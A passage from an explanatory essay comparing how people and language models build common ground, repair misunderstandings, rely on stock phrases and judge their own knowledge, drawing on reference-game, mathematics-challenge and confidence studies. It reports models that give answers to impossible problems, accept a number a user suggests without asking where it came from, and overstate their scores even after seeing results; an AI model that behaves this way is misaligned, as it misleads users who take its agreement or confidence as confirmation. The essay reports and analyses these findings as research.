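Pairs of people also used about 75 fewer words with each round. Two copies of GPT-5.2 used roughly 1,355 words in the first round, about three times as many as people did, and 1,384 in the last.

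The chats show how people saved so many words. One pair discussed several descriptions of a basket before settling on "scary rodent", and another referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there would understand. GPT-5.2 as matcher typically repeated the director's whole description to confirm it had placed a basket, where a person would type "done". One human director shortened her description to "the front facing rabbit with feet", using a detail the model had kept asking about. The model confirmed the basket but added the rabbit's red eyes back to the description.

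GPT-5.2 also made mistakes that had little to do with names. As director, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, or described the wrong basket. In one game, a human matcher pointed out that she had already placed the basket it was describing. The model replied that this was correct, and she ended up with another error. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the model losing track of the list.

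The researchers' instructions may have made things worse. The instructions told GPT-5.2 that the feedback from the previous round showed different baskets, although it showed the same ones in another order. This could well have made the model less likely to reuse a name. The instructions also had the matcher prepare a question for every basket, even when only one seemed to fit, which may explain some of the needless checking. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 75% with simpler instructions, but Zeng and colleagues tried each variation only once or twice, and the simpler version seems to have kept the statement that the baskets were different.

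Zeng and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning for the main experiment so that it would answer quickly, although their instructions still had it write out step by step what set a basket apart before it sent each message. With the built-in reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was 92% at the low and medium settings and 100% at the high one. They see no sign of common ground in these games either, because accuracy didn't rise steadily and the models still used as many words. The word counts do support their view, but a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to improve, so the accuracy figures are little evidence of whether the models learned from each other.

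The people noticed the difference. They rated human partners between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and similar qualities, but mostly rated GPT-5.2 below 3.

### Fifty turns with tangrams

Two copies of a model did much better in a similar game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), both partners saw a grid of ten tangrams. The director described one in a single message, and the matcher picked one but could not reply. Both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice. The partners swapped roles after every turn. They played 50 turns, and each figure came up once in each block of ten.

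| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, by the end | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | In between | About 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 scored low in the first block, so being identical was not enough for them to understand each other. They improved only once they had descriptions and results to refer back to, which shows that they learned from the game, but they didn't shorten their descriptions. Jones and colleagues point out that speaking and listening take effort for people, while a language model has no comparable reason to be brief.

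People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. About 68% of the descriptions by pairs of people were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% when GPT-5 was paired with itself. Most of GPT-5's descriptions in those pairs listed shapes and angles, with or without an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

The study also measured how much partners reused each other's words, by comparing two descriptions of the same figure:

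overlap = words in both descriptions / all the different words in either

If "leaping dancer, raised arm" becomes "leaping dancer", two of the four words are in both descriptions, so the overlap is 0.5, even though the partners have reused every word they still need. Shortening a description lowers the score, which is one reason why GPT-5 pairs, whose descriptions stayed long and stable, had about twice the overlap of human pairs by the end. Zeng and colleagues divided by the number of words in the new description alone, which gives 1 in this example. With either formula, high overlap is a sign of an efficient pact only if the descriptions also get shorter.

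### What brevity does and doesn't fix

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. With these instructions, a long description of a dancer with a raised arm and a tiny foot could become "leaping dancer". The researchers compared 39 people playing with this version, 39 playing with the original and 32 pairs of people.

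The new instructions made descriptions in mixed pairs as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved slightly. The share of people who thought the model was human rose from 12% to 59%, compared with 84% for real people. But mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words.

Length can't explain the remaining gap. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions reached high accuracy with short names, although Jones and colleagues had developed the instructions on such pairs and hadn't planned this as a formal test. They suspect that partners must already see the figures in similar ways. "Leaping dancer" only works if the matcher can see a dancer in the same figure. Two copies of a model share training, and two people share human vision and a lot of experience. On this view, forming a convention depends on the pair, so two partners who are each capable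 of it may still fail together.

Zeng and colleagues' results with pairs of different models fit this idea. When GPT-5.2 directed Claude Opus 4.5, the pair placed 25% of the baskets correctly in the first round and 8% in the last. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started at 83% or 92% and fell to 50%. But the researchers had developed their instructions for GPT-5.2, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

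### Why two copies learned in one game and not in the other

The two studies had similar results for mixed pairs, but pairs of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99% while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. Several differences between the games could explain these opposite trends.

In the tangram game, feedback came after every turn and showed the exact figure, while in the basket game it came only after a full round of 12. After ten turns of the tangram game, the conversation contained a description of each figure with the right answer, which a model can look up whenever the figure returns. Alternating roles probably helped too, since each copy of GPT-5 both wrote and interpreted descriptions, while a GPT-5.2 director never had to find a basket from someone else's words.

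GPT-5 also played with its built-in reasoning at a low setting, whereas in the main experiment GPT-5.2 had only the notes its instructions required. GPT-5.2's accuracy mostly held up in the few games where its built-in reasoning was on. The tangram game also marked one figure at a time, so the director couldn't lose its place in a list. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Still, the basket game doesn't show that models can't use a shared history at all.

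### Shared history or shared habits?

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they learned them from each other, or because both would have used them anyway. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by having 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play another tangram game at a high reasoning setting and comparing them with recordings of 42 human pairs.

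They then created artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another pair that was describing the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers had described the figure before, but never to each other. If partners build up their own names for things, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

When people talked to each other in real conversations, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, after the researchers had grouped close variants such as "angular piece" and "angular shape". Such expressions were rare in the artificial pairs, and 13 of the 21 pairs had none. For GPT-5, the average share of turns with a common expression was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so agents that had never interacted overlapped as much as partners did.

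This shows that high overlap between two copies of a model is no evidence of a conceptual pact. It doesn't rule out a pact, because real pairs could hardly have scored above 98%. GPT-5 used about 59 tokens per turn and people about seven. Two descriptions as long as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch" will nearly always have something in common. In the middle of the game, real and artificial pairs of GPT-5 did differ modestly in how often partners reused expressions.

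The length of the descriptions is better evidence. People had cut the number of content words per round by about half midway through the game and by about 70% near the end, while GPT-5 had cut it by only around 10%. GPT-5 had fewer chances to shorten its descriptions, because the software ended a game if the model revealed a figure's hidden label. It described each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people had already shortened theirs by the second mention.

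Wang's team deliberately set no limit or penalty on message length, but training that discourages long messages seems to help. Wang and colleagues cite work by Saujas Vaduguru and others in which models formed conventions only when training rewarded both success and short messages. According to Jones and colleagues, those models also formed conventions with human listeners. In another 2025 project, Yilun Hua and colleagues trained models to form such conventions, and their messages became up to 26% shorter. This suggests that models are long-winded because ordinary training does little to reward brevity, not because they cannot reuse a short name. It is less clear whether such training also teaches a model to keep the names it uses with one partner separate from those it uses with another.

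### Carrying on without checking

Grounding also matters in everyday chatbot conversations, which rarely involve matching pictures. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that language models attempted grounding far less often than people and tended to carry on as if common ground already existed. The group later studied records of real chatbot conversations. Zeng and colleagues report that models started grounding much less often than people did, and that early grounding failures predicted trouble later in the conversation.

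Users often leave out details at first and add them later. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues imitated this by splitting complete requests into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole request at once. They often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and relied on it even after the user supplied more information. A person who had assumed too much would more often notice and start again.

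When people talk to a model, they have to do most of the adapting. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people worked on puzzles with GPT-4.1. A Helper, who saw the solution, told a Worker which four of 24 patterned pieces to use and where to place them. The person took one role and the model took the other. The pairs didn't become more accurate over four puzzles. When the Helper could see the board, people in that role used fewer words as they went on, but GPT-4.1 did not. It kept writing descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

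When the Helper couldn't see the board, some people started calling pieces by code numbers such as "ID16". Only the model had access to these numbers until it used them in the chat. They are a kind of agreed name, but they suit the software better than the person, who has to remember them or ask for a list. Poelitz and colleagues didn't include pairs of people, so the study can't show how much faster two people would have learned. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

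*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) cites studies in which models asked more clarifying questions than people did, and asked more as the conversation went on. Many of the questions were too general to resolve the problem. People tend to consider whether a question is worth the effort, and usually give up after asking one or two.

### "Are you sure?"

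To study repair, Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models point out a problem themselves and how they react when a user does. They used 2,511 school mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one of the impossible problems, Faye arranges −6 crayons in each of 16 rows, and the task is to work out how many crayons she has. A person would probably ask whether the minus sign was a mistake, but Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

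After each answer, the researchers challenged the model by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, or suggesting a different number ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). The number 36 was wrong for every problem that had an answer. The three types of challenge correspond roughly to the vague and specific signals that people use, and the ranges in the table cover all three.

| Model | Solvable problems, right at first (%) | Impossible problems, recognised at first (%) | Right answers to solvable problems kept after a challenge (%) | Wrong answers to impossible problems put right after a challenge (%) |
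|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 41 | 99 | About 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 42 | 98 | 13–46 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 45 | 97–100 | About 5–10 |
| Mistral 7B | 85 | 40 | 63–92 | About 20–30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 95 | 18 | 57–69 | 45–52 |

All five models gave a number for more than half of the impossible problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that this is partly because training on human ratings rewards answering over holding back. But they had told the models to put their final answer in a box, which makes a number look like the expected response. Many of the wrong answers pointed out the flaw in the problem before giving a number. About 70% of Claude's wrong answers and 42% of Phi-4's did so, according to a simple program that classified such remarks with 75% accuracy.

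A good partner would reconsider when challenged, keep a right answer and correct a wrong one. GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek's model changed many of its answers, including a large share of the right ones. Claude came closest to this on the solvable problems, keeping nearly all its right answers and correcting some of the wrong ones.

Claude did badly, however, when the user suggested a number for an impossible problem. It answered 36 in 1,127 cases, while GPT-4o hardly ever gave in. Accepting the number isn't always unreasonable, since a user who proposes 36 may know something that the problem leaves out. But if the model doesn't ask where the number came from, the two only appear to agree, because the information is still missing, and the user may take the model's answer as confirmation.

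These results come from one subject and a scripted user who never explained the doubt, and the models were fairly old apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The matching games are also dated, because OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The differences between models are probably the most lasting result, and they mean that a user who has learned how one chatbot reacts to a challenge can't rely on another to react the same way.

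### When a good question makes people less careful

Chatbots increasingly ask questions before they answer, which should help when requests leave out details. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such questions affect users. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

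The researchers had written the answers in advance and put an error into two of the three. In the smart lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Its answer then followed that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
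|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Errors that participants pointed out | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The others suggest that people who had answered questions felt understood and checked less. They were also more satisfied with the assistant, although their general trust in it was no higher. People accepted the answer 60% of the time when the error was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it was in another part. They pointed out 23% of the errors in the parts covered by a question, compared with 37% of the errors in other parts.

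Grounding offers an explanation. When someone asks a relevant question and then takes account of the answer, the other person has good evidence of being understood, so it makes sense to move on. Here the assistant had taken account of the preference but not the deadline, and users seem to have assumed from its handling of the preference that it had understood the deadline too.

Some of the effect may have a less worrying explanation. Where the assistant had not asked a question, the software chose between two preferences at random, so those parts of the answer suited the user less often. People may have accepted more answers after questions partly because those answers suited them better, and they may have looked more closely at parts they disliked for other reasons. Zheng and colleagues intended to study questions together with the personalised answers they lead to, as users normally encounter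 them, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Testing an assistant that asked the same questions but ignored the replies would show how much of the effect comes from just being asked.

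## How much do people rely on memory, stock phrases and bluff?

Many people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted faulty answers even when the assistant hadn't asked them anything first. People rarely have time in conversation to take in every word, think, and then say something new, yet comparisons with language models often assume they are this careful.

### A fifth of a second to reply

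When one person stops talking, the other typically starts about 200 milliseconds later. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, compare this gap with the roughly 600 milliseconds people need in the laboratory to start naming a picture after seeing it. They spend about 175 of these recognising what to name, 75 selecting the word, and 350 retrieving its sounds and preparing to pronounce them. People need about 1,500 milliseconds before they start describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball.

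So someone who gives a one-word answer after a gap of 200 milliseconds probably began preparing it at least 400 milliseconds before the other person finished. For a full sentence, they would have to begin about 1,300 milliseconds before. In 38 hours of English telephone calls, the average stretch of speech between pauses lasted 1,680 milliseconds, so a listener would have to start preparing a full-sentence answer after hearing less than a quarter of that stretch. This calculation is rough because a conversation gives speakers more help than an isolated picture does.

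Listeners manage this by predicting what is coming. Levinson and Torreira describe a quiz experiment with two versions of each question. The clue that settles the answer comes early in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" and at the end of "Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?" Recordings of brain activity showed signs of speech planning within half a second of that clue, even if the question was not yet finished.

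The average gap between a yes-no question and the reply ranges from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish, according to Levinson and Torreira. Gaps of at least 700 milliseconds often come before a refusal or another unwelcome reply, so a person who stops to think may seem reluctant. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it answers, but few users will take the delay as a sign of reluctance.

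The timing shows that people plan early, but not that they use ready-made phrases. Such phrases are an obvious way to save time, though, because someone who begins with "To be honest with you" can work out the rest of the sentence while saying those words.

### Counting ready-made phrases

Linguists call stock phrases formulaic. In Alison Wray's widely used definition, a sequence of words is formulaic if speakers store and retrieve it whole, or appear to, instead of building it from grammar each time. The definition covers idioms such as "spill the beans", greetings such as "What's up?" and ordinary combinations such as "strong tea".

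Researchers can't directly observe a speaker retrieving a phrase from memory, so they count indirect signs of it. Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren counted combinations that speakers prefer to equally grammatical alternatives, such as "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea". Pauline Foster had native speakers mark the sequences that seemed ready-made to them. Nancy Oppenheim compared practice and final versions of a short speech and counted the strings of words that appeared in both.

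| Study | What counted as formulaic | Share of the language |
|---|---|---|
| Erman and Warren (2000) | Conventional combinations of words | 52–58% |
| Foster (2001) | Sequences that native speakers judged ready-made | 32% |
| Oppenheim (2000) | Strings repeated between practice and final speech | 48–80%, average 66% |

These figures differ so much because they measure different things. Erman and Warren's test shows that a phrase is conventional, but a speaker could still build "strong tea" word by word, knowing that the two words go together. Oppenheim's speakers had just practised, so her figure includes what they remembered of their own earlier attempts. In 1976, the linguist Dwight Bolinger claimed that speakers do at least as much remembering as putting together, which fits the higher estimates but not Foster's.

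Aerni and colleagues left short phrases out of their search for overlap between chatbot replies and the web, so the overlap they found can't be compared with any of these percentages. A stock phrase can be the best thing to say. People tell a mourner "I'm sorry for your loss" because the speaker and the mourner both know what it means, and an original remark could easily go wrong.

### Moses and the ark

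When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson warned participants that some questions might contain an error, but the participants still answered the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time. The effect disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses, so people check only that the name roughly fits.

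A polite listener might notice the mistake and answer what the speaker evidently meant to ask. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this explanation by offering "can't say" as an option for every question. They gave 98 students 40 questions, half of them faulty, and the students still fell for 49% of the faulty ones. Some of these errors may have come from not knowing the facts involved, since a separate group of students knew only 70% of them. In later experiments, letting participants win or lose money on their answers reduced the errors only a little. Politeness and lack of effort therefore seem to explain little of the effect.

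The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira calls this kind of comprehension "good enough". Readers often settle for an interpretation that suits their purpose, even if the grammar rules it out. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence can only mean that she dressed herself.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave people and OpenAI's models questions with a false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. They also gave them puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Most people's first thought is that the camera costs 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 by itself. If c is the price of the camera:

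c + (c + 1) = 1.40, so c = 0.20

| | Puzzles, right (%) | Puzzles, tempting wrong answer (%) | False premise noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 18 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 88 |

GPT-3 made the same mistakes as people, but more often, while ChatGPT with GPT-4 made far fewer. The chatbots usually wrote out their steps for the puzzles, but GPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers told it to give only a short answer.

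Practice could explain part of this. Hagendorff and colleagues think the newer models had probably trained on similar puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the right answer repeats a number from the question, and GPT-3's accuracy on it rose from 2% to 92% when the prompt included two solved examples. A person who remembers the trick from a magazine has the same advantage. The false-premise questions are too varied for a single trick, so practice with puzzles explains less of the improvement on them.

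Models don't make all the mistakes that people do. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until you try to say what it means. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested models of the time on two illusions that depend on meaning, including this one, and one that depends on grammar. The models resembled people more on the grammatical illusion.

### When the conclusion sounds right

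Familiar content also affects how people reason. Many people accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the argument that all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new reasoning problems and gave them to 985 people in Britain and five models from Google and OpenAI. Both people and models did better when the logically correct answer also fitted their beliefs. The main mistake both made was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas,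 then…", both did well whatever the content.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the hardest task in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which two cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly pick beer and 16.

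There are six ways to choose two cards, so guessing succeeds one time in six. Overall, Lampinen's participants did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules, though for two of them the difference was not quite statistically significant.

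People and models differed more in their errors than in their scores. People tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card that is irrelevant to the rule, such as F. Some of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarities. Models may have copied people's faulty reasoning from the training text. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes judging an argument by its conclusion a useful shortcut outside a logic test. The first explanation could also apply to people, since children grow up hearing bad arguments. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

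The best newer models show very little of this bias, but most still show some. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 short arguments and measured it as:

bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average bias was 10.8 percentage points. The best models were below 2, and the worst was at 46.9. The high figures are suspect because the study counted conclusions made of nonsense words ("some zimons are not glorps") as unbelievable. Given how many arguments of each kind the study used, a program that rejected every argument would be right 78% of the time when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict, so it would appear to have a bias of 52 points even though it had no beliefs.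 This problem doesn't affect the best models, which got nearly everything right. The study had no human participants, but content probably influences those models less than it influences most people.

### Claiming to know

In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew a list of financial terms, including three the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". Most participants claimed at least some knowledge of an invented term, and those who considered themselves experts in finance claimed more. In a similar test with biology terms, self-described experts claimed to know invented terms even after a warning that some terms didn't exist.

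Another experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes such claims. Some participants first took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable. They then claimed to know more nonexistent American towns than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz.

Psychologists call this overclaiming. People may do it without lying, because "annualized credit" sounds like many real terms and a vague sense of familiarity may be enough to make them think they know it. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it did so because his name was familiar. But people also have a reputation to protect, and according to *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, they are more likely to overclaim on subjects that matter to their self-image, such as religion.

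People also overestimate how well they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of the items, participants gave themselves lower ratings on those four. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or recipes.

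People may be overconfident because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, a possibility discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. That can't be the whole explanation, because people are also overconfident about things nobody operates. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could identify the correct explanation from a short list.

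### Who notices a bad result?

Rozenblit and Keil's participants became more modest after trying to explain something. In 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues tested whether chatbots do the same. People and chatbots predicted football results and Oscar winners, answered trivia questions or identified drawings, and estimated their own scores before and after. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that both overestimated their scores beforehand, but only people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 after the test. Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 drawings on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

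People were not better judges in every task. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) reports an early version of the football study, in which ChatGPT's confidence matched its accuracy well, people were slightly underconfident, and Google's Bard was somewhat overconfident. Neither the people nor the chatbots could tell very well which of their predictions would turn out right. All these chatbots are now old.

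Such comparisons also depend on how hard the questions are. If someone is 75% confident in every answer, she is overconfident by 15 points on questions she gets right 60% of the time, and underconfident by the same amount on questions she gets right 90% of the time. People adjust to difficulty, but usually not enough, so the same person can seem overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models for their confidence first and for the answer separately. This reduced overconfidence and made the models' confidence vary with difficulty more as people's does.

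What a model writes about its confidence may also be less accurate than the probabilities it computes. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) therefore distinguishes methods that ask a model how sure it is from methods that infer its confidence from outside. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, people and models who are asked directly both tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but both are too confident overall. It adds that part of the models' problem may be communicating their uncertainty. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models contain signs that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

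Users add to the problem by misjudging how reliable a model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. These judgements were generally less accurate than the probabilities the model itself assigned. The gap narrowed when they chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Chatbot users have only the wording to go by, whereas a listener may also notice an unsure speaker hesitating or looking away.

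### Do brains predict the next word?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and there is evidence that listeners predict words too. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to a half-hour radio story. Other volunteers read the same story and guessed each next word, and their guesses agreed fairly well with GPT-2's predictions.

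The team then used GPT-2's internal representation of each word to predict the electrical activity in the patients' brains. This worked better than chance even several hundred milliseconds before the word began. After the word began, the activity also reflected how surprising it was:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

A word's surprisal is the negative log of its probability given the preceding words. Pretraining minimises the same quantity for tokens. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word from its context and compare the prediction with the word that arrives.

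Brain activity before a word is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a brain that is still processing "salt and" may show activity that goes with "pepper" without having predicted it. In 2025, Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same early pattern when they analysed the sound of the story instead of brain activity, even though a sound recording can't predict anything. In other experiments, people look at a cake as soon as they hear "the boy is eating", which is more direct evidence of prediction.

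Surprisal only partly explains how the brain responds to words. About 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, scalp electrodes record a response called the N400. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* notes that surprisal from modern language models accounts for many of these responses but overestimates some and underestimates others, for example with certain grammatical errors. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that people choose what to say by picking a probable next word, because these responses concern how people process what they hear.

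There is good evidence that human thinking doesn't depend on the brain's language areas. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson describe people who lost nearly all their language to brain damage but can still do arithmetic, play chess and solve logic problems. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to sums or logic puzzles, which activate other areas.

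Words can still help people think, and much of what they reason about reached them through language. But the separation between language and thought means that people may understand something they can't put into words, or talk fluently about something they don't understand. A language model has to handle both language and thought with a single network. The nearest thing to such a division is the one Merullo and colleagues found between weights needed for recitation and weights needed for logic, but arithmetic depended on the recitation weights.

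### A teapot instead of a compass

Children imitate a great deal, but they also find things out for themselves. In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models are good at imitation but not at discovery. They regard these models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know.

In one experiment, people and language models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler goes with compasses, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in about 85% of such problems, and adults in about 95%. Five language models did so in about 8% to 75%, with GPT-4 scoring highest. The models did better when asked only which objects belong together.

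The researchers also discuss experiments with a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Young children work out the rule by trying different blocks. Language models had trouble finding it even when given descriptions of what the children had tried.

The paper's title ends with the word "yet", and GPT-4 was only ten points behind the children in the teapot experiment. Later results count against the stronger claim that models can't discover an unfamiliar rule by trying things. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, which requires this. Astra may have practised on similar puzzles, though, while a child playing with blocks has had no such preparation. The teapot question is no longer a good test, because the paper has been public since 2023 and newer models may well have trained on it.

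## Can a system that answers from memory and imitation understand?

Some researchers conclude that language models understand nothing, because of how the models learn and produce their replies. Nobody concludes this about people, although people can talk fluently about things they don't understand. The dispute goes back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. If judges can't tell, he argued, we have as much reason to say that the machine thinks as we have to say that other people do.

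### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tried to show that sensible conversation, however good, doesn't prove intelligence. Turing's test depends on how gullible the judge is, so Block first proposed a stricter version, in which a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything someone might type. He then described a machine that meets this condition.

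Block imagined a huge team of programmers writing down every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one partner always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might always answer as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that start with those three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine talks as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it made belonged to the programmer who thought of it.

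Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, though the process need not be like ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and laughed at our films, he would call them intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He also thought that a machine's intelligence need not belong to its makers. A machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own, just as people do, however much they owe to their parents.

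A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that we can tell the machine from a person by its linguistic behaviour, without looking inside. A judge could, for example, ask about this morning's news or keep typing after the hour is up. Block had considered both objections. Someone stranded on an island for 25 years wouldn't know the news either, and the programmers could prepare for a longer test. People have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

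### Why no language model is that machine

Suppose a speaker has 20 sensible choices for each word. The number of possible messages of 20 words is then:

20^20 ≈ 10^26

If Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for very large models, one with a trillion weights can store about 3.6 × 10^12 bits. Even if each message took only one bit, the model could store only about one in 30 trillion of the possible 20-word messages. The result doesn't depend much on assuming 20 choices per word. With five choices, there are still about 10^14 messages of 20 words and 10^28 of 40 words.

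These are single messages, and the machine needs a reply for every possible course of the conversation. Block's own rough estimate for an hour-long exchange was 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair answer, but it means his verdict on the machine doesn't apply to any system we can build.

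A language model that replies sensibly to a message nobody has written before must have found regularities that let a limited number of weights cover a vast number of cases. Some regularities are very shallow, so replying without a table of stored conversations doesn't show understanding. ELIZA, a short program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, had no such table. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program found the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. This trick works for any number of sentences about fathers, and some users became attached to the program.

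Other regularities are deeper, such as those Claude 3.5 Haiku used to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas and to add 36 and 59. A single model can evidently generalise in several ways, so researchers have to work out for each task what the model uses instead of a lookup table.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object to what a language model learns from, whatever process it uses. They distinguish form, which is the visible or audible side of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

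M ⊆ E × I

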